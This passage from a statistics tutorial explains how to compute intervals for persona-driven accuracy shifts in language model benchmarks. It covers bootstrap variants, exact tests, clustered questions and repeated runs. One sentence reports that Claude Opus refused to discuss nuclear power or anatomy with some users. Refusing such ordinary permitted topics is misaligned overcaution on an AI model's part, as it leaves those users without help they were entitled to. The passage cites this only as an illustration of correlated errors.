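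Extra redraws bring the interval closer to the one that an unlimited number of redraws would produce, which for group A is still about −4.3 to −0.5. Only more data can narrow the interval. Extra redraws also don't improve the estimate of the shift, because they always centre on the observed −2.4 points.

Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random draws, makes the result reproducible. *Concise-9B* (2026), a paper on shortening a model's reasoning, derives the seed from the data being compared, so a comparison that appears in two of its tables has the same interval in both.

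### Whether an average needs the bootstrap

The evidence so far supports Miller's objection that a plain average over many questions doesn't need the bootstrap. The formula and the bootstrap agree for group A and for Hanna and Feng's data. Soboroff (2014) found that both kinds of interval had excellent coverage for average scores of search systems, except where the systems performed extremely badly.

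The bootstrap standard error for an average is always slightly too small. Hesterberg shows that it equals the usual formula multiplied by √((n − 1)/n). The difference is negligible with 1,000 questions (0.05%) but is 5% with ten.

The bootstrap is also unreliable on small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated many data sets and found that both the standard formula and the bootstrap reached the intended coverage with many questions but not with few. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the percentile bootstrap's coverage for a single accuracy of 80% or more is routinely below 95% with fewer than 50 questions, so other interval types are needed in that case.

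A calculator is enough to compute the interval for group A's shift alone. Computing it with both the formula and the bootstrap is still an easy way to check the code, since a large disagreement on 1,000 questions usually means a bug, such as two lists of scores in different orders. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities other than a plain average.

**Averages over unequal subjects.** Many benchmarks report the average of the accuracies in each subject, so that a large subject doesn't dominate. Suppose another benchmark has 900 history questions and 100 chemistry questions, and a user description has these effects:

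| Subject | Questions | Lost | Gained | Shift | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 900 | 36 | 27 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| Chemistry | 100 | 12 | 5 | −7.0 | 4.1 |

The shift is −1.6 points over all 1,000 questions, but the average of the two subject shifts is −4.0 points. To get an interval for that average, the evaluator redraws 900 history questions and 100 chemistry questions separately, computes the two shifts, and averages them. Drawing from all 1,000 together would let the number of chemistry questions vary from about 80 to 120 between redraws. The interval runs from −8.1 to +0.1, and the 100 chemistry questions contribute about 95% of the variance. The standard error can also be calculated with a formula, half of √(0.9² + 4.1²), but the bootstrap needs no new derivation when the weights become more complicated.

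**Relative declines.** Group A's error rate rose from 20.0% to 22.4%, so the model made 12% more errors, a ratio of 1.12. Both error rates are uncertain, so the evaluator counts the errors under each version in every redraw, divides the new version's count by the old version's, and takes percentiles of the ratios. The interval runs from roughly 2% to 23% more errors. *Concise-9B* computes its intervals for ratios the same way, using the same redraws as for its differences.

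Intervals for ratios are often lopsided, which makes the usual "estimate ± 1.96 standard errors" unreliable. In a medical example from Hesterberg, 55 of 3,338 people with high blood pressure developed cardiovascular disease, compared with 21 of 2,676 people with low blood pressure, so the risk was 2.1 times as high in the first group. The usual calculation gives an interval from 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1, the ratio for equal risk. Doing the same calculation on the logarithm of the ratio and converting back gives about 1.25 to 3.5, which excludes 1. An analyst could therefore choose the scale that gave the preferred answer. The percentile bootstrap gives 1.31 to 3.70 on either scale, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the redrawn ratios.

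**F1 and similar scores.** F1 measures how well a model finds the members of a category, such as messages that need urgent medical attention. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of urgent messages the model flags, FP is the number of other messages it flags by mistake, and FN is the number of urgent messages it misses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are urgent. The model flags 40 of them at baseline and 35 with a user description, and it flags 20 other messages by mistake in both cases. Accuracy falls by 0.5 points, but F1 falls from 72.7% to 66.7%.

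F1 is computed over a set of messages, so there are no per-message differences to average. The evaluator has to use Bestgen's form of the bootstrap, which computes F1 for both versions on the same redrawn messages and subtracts one from the other. If the category is very rare, some redraws may contain no messages from it. F1 is then undefined for those redraws, which means the benchmark is too small for this score.

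lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, the documentation for a popular benchmarking tool, also describes using a formula for the standard error of an average and the bootstrap for every other score, including F1. The tool's bootstrap function takes one list of results at a time, so it gives the standard error of one run's F1. An evaluator who wants an interval for the shift still has to redraw the two runs together.

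### Groups that answer different questions

When two groups share no questions, there is nothing to pair. The evaluator draws from each group's questions separately, keeping each group at its original size, then computes the two accuracies and subtracts. Repeating this and taking percentiles gives the interval, as before:

```
for r from 1 to 10000:
    picks1 = n1 random questions from group 1, repeats allowed
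    picks2 = n2 random questions from group 2, repeats allowed
    redraw[r] = 100 * (mean(score1[picks1]) - mean(score2[picks2]))
```

For plain accuracies, √(SE₁² + SE₂²) gives the same standard error for the difference as the bootstrap. These intervals are wide. If a model scores 75% on 240 science questions and 80% on 240 humanities questions, the difference is −5.0 percentage points with a standard error of 3.8, and the interval runs from −12.5 to +2.5.

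A comparison can also be paired within subjects and disjoint between them. In the history and chemistry example, an evaluator may ask whether the description lowers accuracy more in chemistry than in history. Each redraw then takes 900 history differences and 100 chemistry differences, averages each set, and subtracts the history average from the chemistry average. The shift in chemistry is 6.0 points worse than in history, but the interval for that gap is wide, from −14.1 to +2.1, mostly because there are only 100 chemistry questions.

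Separate draws make the bootstrap's slight narrowness worse, because the factor √((n − 1)/n) then depends on the size of each sampling group instead of the total. In an extreme case Hesterberg encountered, a British government survey of welfare cheating had two people in each sampling group. Redrawing within groups of two makes the standard error 29% too small, however many groups there are. Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample has 20 questions in each of 57 subjects, so redrawing within subjects would make the standard error about 2.5% too small. When every subject has m questions, multiplying the standard error by √(m/(m − 1)) corrects it.

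## Choosing the interval type when questions are few

Group A's interval barely depends on the method. With 96 discordant questions out of 1,000, the formula, the percentile bootstrap and every other bootstrap interval described below give about −4.3 to −0.5. The methods start to disagree when only a handful of questions are discordant, which is common with a few dozen questions per group and can also happen in a large benchmark.

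### Four lost questions out of forty

Suppose an evaluator has only 40 questions for a group. With the user description, the model misses 4 questions that it answers correctly without the description, and none change the other way, so accuracy shifts by −10.0 points. The percentile interval, the type of bootstrap interval used so far, runs from −20.0 to −2.5, which excludes zero.

The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong answers, gives weaker evidence of an effect. It uses only the discordant questions, those whose result changed. If the description had no effect, each of these questions would be equally likely to be lost or gained, and all four would change in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. This is the p-value, the chance of a result at least this lopsided when there is no true effect, and it is well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

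The interval excludes zero when fewer than 2.5% of the redraws have a shift of zero or more. Because the sample has four lost questions and no gained ones, a redraw's shift can reach zero only if the redraw contains none of those four. Each of the 40 picks avoids them with probability 0.9, so this happens in 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, of redraws, and the interval excludes zero. The bootstrap gives gains zero probability because the sample has none, but a sample of 40 would contain no gained question 13% of the time even if the true rate of gains were 5%.

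A larger benchmark doesn't help if the number of discordant questions (those lost or gained) stays the same. With 4 lost and none gained out of 1,000, 1.8% of bootstrap resamples miss all four and the interval is −0.8 to −0.1 percentage points, but the exact test's p-value is still 0.125. If all the changes are losses, it takes six to get the p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.031), since five give 0.0625.

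### Other ways to turn redraws into an interval

The percentile interval is one of four common types. All of them start from the same redraws.

| Interval | 4 lost, none gained, 40 questions |
|---|---|
| Percentile | −20.0 to −2.5 |
| Basic | −17.5 to 0.0 |
| Studentised | −24.4 to −2.5 |
| BCa | −22.5 to −2.5 |

**Basic.** The basic interval, which Hesterberg calls the reverse percentile interval, is the percentile interval flipped around the observed shift. Here the shift is −10.0 points and the percentile interval runs from −20.0 to −2.5, so the basic interval runs from −17.5 to 0. The method assumes that the estimate misses the truth in the same way that the redraws miss the estimate. This works when the estimate is simply biased, but it fails when the data are skewed, as they are here, where a few questions have a difference of −1 and the rest have 0. A sample of 40 can easily contain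 too few of the rare losses, so a good interval should extend further below the estimate than above it. The basic interval does the opposite, which is the only reason it touches zero in this example. Hesterberg advises against using it in practice.

**Studentised.** The studentised interval, or bootstrap-t, allows for the fact that each redraw has its own standard error. For every redraw the evaluator computes

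t = (redraw's shift − observed shift) / redraw's standard error

and finds the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t. The interval's lower end is the observed shift minus the 97.5th percentile times the observed standard error, and its upper end uses the 2.5th percentile in the same way. In the example the two percentiles are −1.58 and 3.04, and the standard error is 4.74 points.

The bootstrap-t interval corrects for skewness better than the others, but it can be unstable. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, warn that it sometimes produces very long intervals, particularly when the analyst resamples the data without assuming a distribution for them. With right-or-wrong scores, a redraw with no wrong answers has a standard error of zero, so its t is infinite. If the original sample has four wrong answers, this happens in 1.5% of redraws, and the endpoints stay finite.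 If it has three, this happens in 4.4%, and the lower end of the interval becomes minus infinity. The method also needs a standard error for every redraw. Where no formula exists, the evaluator has to bootstrap each redraw again, and 100 inner redraws for each of 10,000 outer ones means a million extra calculations.

**BCa.** The bias-corrected and accelerated interval reads its endpoints from the sorted redraws, as the percentile interval does, but uses different percentiles. In place of 2.5% and 97.5% it uses

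Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

with z = −1.96 for the lower end and +1.96 for the upper end. Φ turns a position on the bell curve into the share of the curve below it. The bias correction z₀ depends on the share of redraws below the observed shift, and is zero if that share is half. The acceleration a measures how fast the standard error changes as the true shift changes. For an average it comes from the skewness of the per-question differences dᵢ around their mean d̄:

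a = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)³ / ( 6 (Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²)^1.5 )

If z₀ and a are both zero, the BCa interval is the same as the percentile interval. In the example, both are about −0.07, so BCa uses the 0.8th and 94.6th percentiles.

The value of z₀ depends on how ties are counted, because 21% of the example's redraws have a shift of exactly −10.0, the observed value. For the figures above, half of these ties were counted as below the observed value, as described in the manual of MedCalc, a statistics program. Counting none of them would change the interval to −27.5 to −5.0.

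BCa shifts the interval in the right direction for skewed data, but this also makes the interval more likely to exclude zero. With three questions lost and none gained, the percentile interval is −17.5 to 0.0. The BCa interval is −20.0 to −2.5, which excludes zero even though the exact p-value is 0.25. Bestgen recommends BCa for comparing language systems, except on very small test sets.

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in language models, uses percentile intervals but switches to BCa when the skewness of the bootstrap distribution exceeds 0.5. This rule is sensible for many scores but works badly when only a few answers are lost. With 40 questions and four lost, the absolute skewness is 0.42, so the rule keeps the percentile interval. With three lost, it is 0.51, so the rule switches to the BCa interval, which excludes zero on even weaker evidence.

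Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval is a simpler fix. Bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples, so it moves the percentiles outwards. The lower percentile goes from 2.5% to about 0.9% with ten observations, or 2.0% with 40. Only 1.5% of the example's redraws reach zero, so the expanded interval still excludes zero.

### How often small-sample intervals contain the true value

Simulations can measure coverage directly because the person running them sets the true value. *Some Notes Pertaining to Ch. 14 of E&T*, course notes on Efron and Tibshirani's bootstrap textbook, compare the interval types on small samples at an intended coverage of 95%, in settings including the mean of a strongly skewed (exponential) distribution and the variance of a bell-shaped one.

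| Interval | Skewed mean, n = 16 | Skewed mean, n = 36 | Variance, n = 16 | Variance, n = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 89.8% | 92.4% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| BCa | 91.1% | 93.2% | 87.1% | 91.5% |
| Studentised | 95.4% | 95.1% | 95.3% | 94.4% |

The misses also fall mostly on one side. For the skewed mean with 16 observations, the percentile interval missed in one direction 9.1% of the time and in the other 1.1%, when each should be 2.5%. Hesterberg worked out how many observations from the same skewed distribution each type needs for the miss rate on both sides to be between 2.25% and 2.75%. The studentised interval needs about 100, the percentile interval about 2,400 and the basic interval more than 8,000. Right-or-wrong scores at 85% accuracy are about as skewed, but these figures don't carry over exactly, because such scores take only two values and the studentised interval can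 fail on them.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated language model benchmarks to compare three types of interval. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual ±1.96 formula.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. For each benchmark they computed the formula interval, a percentile bootstrap interval with 10,000 redraws, and a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a prior, a starting assumption about which accuracies are plausible. They then counted how many intervals contained the true accuracy, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%.

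For a single accuracy, the shortfall in coverage mentioned earlier persisted at 100 questions, where the formula's 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula and the bootstrap both give an interval of zero width when a model answers every question correctly, and such perfect scores do occur on real benchmarks of 15 or 20 questions. The Bayesian and Wilson intervals stayed close to their intended coverage at every size. The Wilson interval computes the standard error at each candidate accuracy instead of at the observed one. For 40 right answers out of 40, it is 91.2% to 100%.

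For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues drew two true accuracies independently and simulated answers that tended to be right or wrong on the same questions. The paired formula and the paired bootstrap again undercovered with few questions, while the paired Bayesian interval did much better. The bootstrap also undercovered for F1, so the lack of a simple formula for a score doesn't justify trusting the bootstrap on a small sample.

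The simulations arguably favour the Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that its interval assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Two accuracies drawn this way also differ by 33 points on average, far more than most groups' shifts. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were at first too wide, but their coverage generally stayed at least as good as the formula's. They also tested cases where the second accuracy was equal to the first, 3 points lower or 8 points lower. The paired formula and the Bayesian interval had very similar coverage when the accuracies were equal, and the Bayesian interval had increasingly better coverage than the formula as the gap grew.

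The 40-question case fits this pattern. If a description loses 5% of questions over the whole pool and gains 5%, the true shift is zero, and the percentile interval wrongly excludes zero in about 4% of 40-question samples, which is within its nominal error rate. If it loses 5% and gains none, 13% of samples contain no lost question. The interval for those samples is 0.0 to 0.0, which misses the true shift of −5.0, so coverage can't exceed 87%.

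The exact McNemar test errs in the opposite direction. In the case with no true shift, it gives a p-value below 0.05 in only about 0.5% of samples, because most samples have too few discordant questions to reach that level. The test is arguably too strict overall, but this evaluator has already seen the sample, in which four answers changed, all in the same direction. When exactly four answers change and there is no true shift, all four change in the same direction one time in eight, and the percentile interval excludes zero every time they do. This evidence is too weak to support a public claim that a model serves a group worse.

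### Better methods for a few changed answers

The alternatives differ in how much evidence they need before they exclude a shift of zero.

| Method | 4 lost, none gained, 40 questions | Losses needed to exclude zero, with no gains |
|---|---|---|
| Tango's score interval | −23.1 to −0.4 | 4 |
| Newcombe's score interval | −21.2 to +0.7 | 5 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 3.1% chance of no decline | 5 |
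| Exact McNemar test | p = 0.125 | 6 |

Score intervals extend the idea behind the Wilson interval to a paired shift. Tango's interval contains every shift that a test would not reject when its standard error is computed as if that shift were true. At a shift of zero, this test is the large-sample version of the McNemar test, whose p-value here is 0.046, so the interval only just excludes zero. Newcombe's interval combines the Wilson intervals of the two accuracies, allowing for the correlation between the answers, so it depends on the accuracies themselves. The figure in the table assumes 32 right answers at baseline and uses a small-sample adjustment to the correlation. Both intervals reach further towards large declines than the percentile interval and keep a sensible width when no answer changes.

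The Bayesian row uses the simplest prior, which treats every combination of rates for the four outcomes (right both times, lost, gained, wrong both times) as equally plausible. After four losses and no gains, the probability that gains are really at least as common as losses is (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out on each side, so the interval includes zero. Bowyer and colleagues' paper uses a more elaborate paired model, with public code. It draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior, weights each by how well it predicts the observed counts, resamples using those weights, and takes percentiles of the difference in accuracy.

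With a Bayesian interval, the evaluator can say there is a 95% probability that the shift lies inside it, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow. But the interval depends on the prior. With 40 questions, a prior that gives large shifts a low probability would pull the estimate towards zero, and two evaluators could reasonably disagree about which prior to use. An evaluator who uses this method should choose the prior before seeing the results.

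The sign-flip permutation test suits scores that aren't just right or wrong, such as grades from 0 to 10 or the average of several answers to each question. If the description had no effect, the two scores for a question could be swapped, which would flip the sign of their difference. The test flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Chandrahas's library tries every pattern of signs for 12 or fewer questions and samples patterns for more. With right-or-wrong scores, the test gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar test, because flipping a zero changes nothing. Four nonzero differences have 16 sign patterns, two of which are as extreme as the data, so the p-value is again 0.125.

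When evaluators sample the sign patterns, they should count the observed data as one more pattern. Hesterberg's one-sided p-value is (x + 1)/(r + 1), where r is the number of random patterns and x is the number of those at least as extreme as the data. Without the added pattern, the calculated p-value could be zero, which is impossible for the true p-value. Hesterberg's two-sided p-value is double the smaller of the two one-sided values.

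Chandrahas's library uses the exact McNemar test below 25 discordant questions and the large-sample version above that. Twenty-five is also a good threshold below which to stop relying on the percentile interval. On a 1,000-question benchmark with 25 discordant questions, the percentile interval and the exact test both require 18 losses against 7 gains to show a difference. Group A has 96 discordant questions, well above the threshold.

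Below 25, the evaluator can report the exact p-value with a score interval or a Bayesian interval. If the interval excludes zero but the exact p-value is above 0.05, as with Tango's interval here, the evaluator has reason to collect more questions before claiming a decline. For graded scores on a few dozen questions, the sign-flip test and the studentised interval work well together, provided the differences vary enough that no resample has a standard error near zero.

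Groups with different questions need unpaired intervals. Newcombe also gives a score interval for separate samples. For a Bayesian interval, the evaluator draws several thousand plausible accuracies for each group from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + right answers and 1 + wrong answers, subtracts one group's draws from the other's, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from the t-distribution, a common small-sample fix, raised coverage in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, but with the fewest questions the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide.

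## Choosing what to resample

The bootstrap should resample the same units that the evaluator sampled independently. The intervals so far resample individual questions, which is appropriate only if the evaluator picked the questions independently. When several questions share a reading passage, the unit is the passage, and its questions should be resampled together. When a model answers the same question four times, the unit is still the question. If the evaluator describes a group in only one way, the sample contains one description of that group, however many questions use it.

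### Questions that come in sets

Suppose the 1,000 questions in the invented example came from 200 reading passages, with five questions on each. If group A's description makes the model misread one passage, the model may lose several of that passage's questions at once. Five lost questions on one passage are therefore weaker evidence of a general decline than five lost questions on five passages. A set of related observations like this is a cluster, and the cluster bootstrap redraws whole clusters:

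```
for r from 1 to 10000:
    picks = 200 random passages from the 200, repeats allowed
    diffs = the differences of all questions on the picked passages
    redraw[r] = 100 * mean(diffs)
```

A passage drawn twice contributes all five of its questions twice. If some passages have more questions than others, the total varies between redraws, so each redraw's mean has to be calculated with the number of questions drawn. The observed shift doesn't change. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) notes, about a test with 154 cases from 24 source tables, that clustering changes the resampling unit but not the weight of each case. Field and Welsh (2007), in *Bootstrapping clustered data*, found that the method gives consistent estimates, meaning they approach the right value as the number of clusters grows.

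The design effect measures how much clustering inflates the variance. Let σ² be the variance of one question's difference, m the number of questions per cluster, and r the correlation between the differences of two questions in the same cluster. The sum of the m differences then has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²

because there are m(m − 1) ordered pairs of questions and each adds rσ². Unrelated questions would give only mσ². The ratio of the two is the design effect:

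design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. With five questions per passage and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so group A's standard error rises from 0.98 to 1.31 points and its interval becomes −5.0 to +0.2.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Standard error | Group A's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.98 | −4.3 to −0.5 |
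| 0.05 | 1.2 | 1.07 | −4.5 to −0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.31 | −5.0 to +0.2 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.18 | −6.7 to +1.9 |

The interval includes zero when r is above about 0.14. The 1,000 questions carry as much information as 556 unrelated ones at r = 0.2, and as 200 at r = 1. In the main example the questions are unrelated, so group A's interval remains −4.3 to −0.5.

The evaluator doesn't have to know r, because the cluster bootstrap reproduces whatever correlation the data contain. There is also a formula. Miller gives a clustered standard error for paired differences that simplifies to

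clustered standard error = √( Σ S_c² ) / n

where S_c is the sum, over the questions in cluster c, of each difference minus the overall average difference. A passage with two lost questions adds about 4 to the sum, while two passages with one lost question each add about 2, so losses that bunch together widen the interval.

Miller also computed clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three real benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages.

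| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

The values in the last column are rough because they come from solving the design effect formula for r using the average cluster size. DROP has the largest clusters, at about 16 questions per passage, and the strongest correlation within them. A naive interval for DROP is about a third as wide as it should be.

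These ratios are for one model's accuracy. For a shift, the relevant correlation is between the per-question differences. It is often smaller, because a hard passage lowers accuracy both with and without the description, so its difficulty mostly cancels. But the differences are strongly correlated when a description affects all the questions on one topic together, as when Claude Opus refused to discuss nuclear power or anatomy with some users.

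The widening is often moderate. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, compares models on 1,200 pairs of proposals, six from each of 200 research contexts. Redrawing contexts instead of pairs made its intervals 11% to 27% wider and left the ranking of the models unchanged. Translations of a question also need to be resampled together when an evaluator averages a shift over several languages. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), which compares ways of routing questions between small and large models, treats each question's translations as one cluster.

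### When only a few sources supply the questions

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing a benchmark's questions from fewer sources while keeping its size fixed. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of grade-school maths questions from templates. A small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered problems from 250 templates. Qiu then drew 1,000 sets of 100 problems in each of four ways, ranging from 100 templates with one variant each to ten templates with ten variants each. For every set, Qiu computed an ordinary interval, which treats the problems as unrelated, and an interval based on resampling whole templates. Qiu then checked whether each interval contained the model's accuracy over the full pool.

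| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the accuracy | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

All four designs have the same number of problems, the same mix of difficulty and the same number of answers per problem. The accuracy varies more than three times as much with ten templates as with 100, yet the ordinary interval stays between 13.4 and 13.8 points wide throughout. About three quarters of the variation in success lies between templates, so a second variant of a template adds little. (Coverage in the top row is above 95% because 100 templates are a large share of the 250 in the pool, which makes the sets more alike than draws from an unlimited pool would be.)

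The template bootstrap fixes most of the problem with 50 or 20 templates but covers only 85% with ten. It does much worse in Qiu's other test, which used the public results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. Each draw had 40 tasks. Redrawing whole repositories gave 91% coverage with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. The ordinary interval covered 83% with one repository.

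With one repository, every redraw contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval has no width. With two, a redraw can contain the first repository twice, the second twice, or one of each. The percentile interval runs from one repository's accuracy to the other's, and it contains the true value only when that lies between them. For two independent sources this happens about half the time. More redraws don't help, because the sample contains no other sources. The interval is also too narrow by the factor described earlier, √((n − 1)/n), where n is now the number of clusters instead of the number of questions. The formulas are also unreliable with few clusters, because the usual clustered standard errors assume a large number of them, as Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007) point out in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*.

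One remedy is to estimate r from separate pilot results and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, as Qiu did. The GSM-Symbolic pilot used templates made from other original questions, while the SWE-bench pilot used the results of ten other systems on the same 500 tasks. For ten templates with r = 0.74, the correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8, raising it from 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% for the concentrated GSM-Symbolic designs and to 94% or 95% for SWE-bench, even with one repository.

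The pilot needs enough original questions. With only six, the predicted spread for a single split of the data was off by anywhere from −38% to +20%, and Qiu recommends at least 15. Coverage was also too low for a harder score, which measures the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right. It was only 76% with ten templates. The value of r is specific to one model on one benchmark. Qiu tested single accuracies, so an evaluator comparing groups would need to estimate the correlation of the differences instead, ideally from earlier runs with similar descriptions.

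Without a pilot, the sign-flip test from the previous section still works if the evaluator flips all of a cluster's differences together. As with single lost questions, a p-value below 0.05 then requires at least six clusters, all shifting in the same direction.

When there are too few clusters to resample, a report can make a smaller claim instead. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), which studies models' default answers to problems with several solutions, has one set of 24 problems that are relabelled versions of three. Because three clusters are too few, it treats each of the 24 problems as its own cluster and states that the intervals don't generalize to other classes of problem. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) had three or four sentence templates and reports intervals from resampling templates alongside intervals from resampling items. For a claim about a group of users, if I had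 fewer than about 20 clusters, I would collect more sources before adding questions from the existing ones.

Not every grouping is a cluster, though. Qiu also grouped MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by subject and difficulty. The design effect formula fitted well when whole groups entered or left the sample, but when every sample had the same mix of groups, the ordinary interval covered the true value 99% of the time. A benchmark's subjects are usually a fixed mix chosen by its designers, so an evaluator should keep that mix and redraw questions within each subject, as in the history and chemistry example.

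### Several answers to the same question

Group D's shift is −1.2 points, from 52 lost questions and 40 gained. Its interval, −3.1 to +0.7, is compatible with no decline. Suppose the evaluator wants a clearer answer and runs the baseline and group D's version four times each, and the model gives the same answers every time. The evaluator now has 4,000 differences, with 208 losses and 160 gains. Treating them as 4,000 separate observations halves the standard error and gives an interval from −2.1 to −0.3.

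That interval is wrong. The extra runs contained no new information, and the evaluator would have gotten the same result by copying every row three times. The correct method is to average each question's four scores under each version, subtract to get one difference per question, and resample the 1,000 questions. This again gives −3.1 to +0.7. It is a cluster bootstrap, with each question and all its runs resampled as a unit.

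Real models rarely get the same result on every attempt at a question, so the error is usually smaller than in this example, but still serious. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) gave each model 15 tasks with five attempts per task. It resamples tasks, and reports that intervals computed over individual attempts would typically be about 1.5 times narrower. When only a total is available, a cautious substitute is to use the number of questions as the sample size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) had not kept the individual scores for 670 answers to 52 prompts, so it computes a Wilson interval as if there were 52 observations.

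Resampling the runs instead of the questions is another mistake. *Benchmaxxing Series* (cstorm125, 2026) simulated a 4,000-question benchmark with eight runs per model, comparing a model with an exact copy of itself. One method built 30 artificial runs by picking one of the eight answers to each question, then divided the spread between them by √30, as if they were new data. This method found a difference between the identical models in 40% of simulations, while a test on per-question averages found one in 4.8%, about the 5% expected with a 95% interval. The test on averages also detected a true gain of one point in 99.5% of simulations, compared with 38.5% for a single run.

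That last comparison is the real benefit of extra runs. With K runs of each version, the standard error of the shift is

standard error = √( (B + W/K) / n )

where B and W are, as before, the parts of the variance that come from the questions and from inconsistent answers. Suppose a second baseline run changes 46 of the 1,000 answers. If the model is equally inconsistent with group D's description, then W is about 0.046. The total variance from one run is 0.092, so B is also about 0.046. Four runs of each version would cut the standard error from 0.96 to 0.76 points. If the shift stayed at −1.2, the interval would be −2.7 to +0.3. Unlimited runs would give −2.5 to +0.1, and only more questions could narrow it further.

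The benefit depends on the share of the variance that comes from B, which is also the correlation between repeated differences on the same question. A 2026 simulation and experiment on the engineering blog of the job site Indeed measured this correlation on maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, comparing prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning with prompts that asked for a direct answer. The correlation was 0.89 for Gemma 3 12B, where five runs narrowed the interval by 3%, and 0.02 for Qwen 3 8B, where they narrowed it by 54%. Reasoning made a large, stable difference on many questions for Gemma, while the tiny difference for Qwen was mostly noise between runs.

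User descriptions that have little effect probably resemble the Qwen case. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that inconsistent answers usually add more noise than the choice of questions when an evaluator compares two models on the same questions. For two models trained from the same starting point, the standard error from the questions was only about a sixth of the standard error from the answers. In the opposite case, where a description makes the model refuse certain topics every time, extra runs add almost nothing. Three to five initial runs, as Indeed recommends, are enough to estimate which case applies.

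Averaging scores across runs is also better than taking a majority vote. If a model is right 70% of the time on every question, the majority of three answers is right about 78% of the time. In Indeed's simulation, intervals from three-run majority votes contained the model's true single-answer accuracy only 7% of the time, and five-run intervals never did. Majority voting is appropriate only if users will receive the majority answer.

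Some evaluators use the two-stage bootstrap, which redraws questions and then the runs within each drawn question. This counts the inconsistency between runs twice. The per-question averages already differ partly because of chance in the answers, so redrawing questions reproduces that noise, and redrawing runs adds more of it. In Indeed's simulation with 200 questions and five runs, the cluster bootstrap's intervals contained the true value 95.2% of the time. The two-stage bootstrap's intervals were 31% wider and contained it 98.9% of the time. The extra width shrinks as the runs agree more and disappears if they always agree. Likewise, when resampling passages, redrawing the questions inside each drawn passage is unnecessary.

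An interval computed from the spread between runs has the opposite problem, because it covers only accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, lists several well-known benchmarks that report such intervals. On one of them, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's wider intervals, which also account for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the models, overlap for all 16 pairs.

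### Several descriptions of the same group

Each group in the invented example has one description, so group A's interval does not cover other descriptions of the same people. Generalizing from it would resemble the fixed-effect fallacy in psychology, in which researchers test a few sample stimuli and then treat them as the whole set of interest. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points to a similar error in studies that treat a single answer as representative of all the answers a model might give to a prompt.

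Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested how much the choice of wording matters. They used ten personas, each defined by a gender, a race or ethnicity, or an age group, and conveyed each persona through six kinds of cue. Four gave the user's name or explicitly stated the trait, in either the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, or the user's message. The other two were earlier conversations, written either by real people from the group or by a model imitating them. Each kind of cue had five variations. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 answered 1,666 questions three times per prompt, for about 10.5 million responses.

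Across tasks, models and personas, the results under any two kinds of cue correlated at between 0.91 and 0.96. This sounds reassuring, but a correlation of this kind mostly reflects large differences between tasks and between models, which every cue shares. It can stay high while the much smaller differences between groups change. Weeber and colleagues tested for those differences in 24 combinations of task and trait:

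| How the model learned the trait | Combinations with a significant difference between groups |
|---|---|
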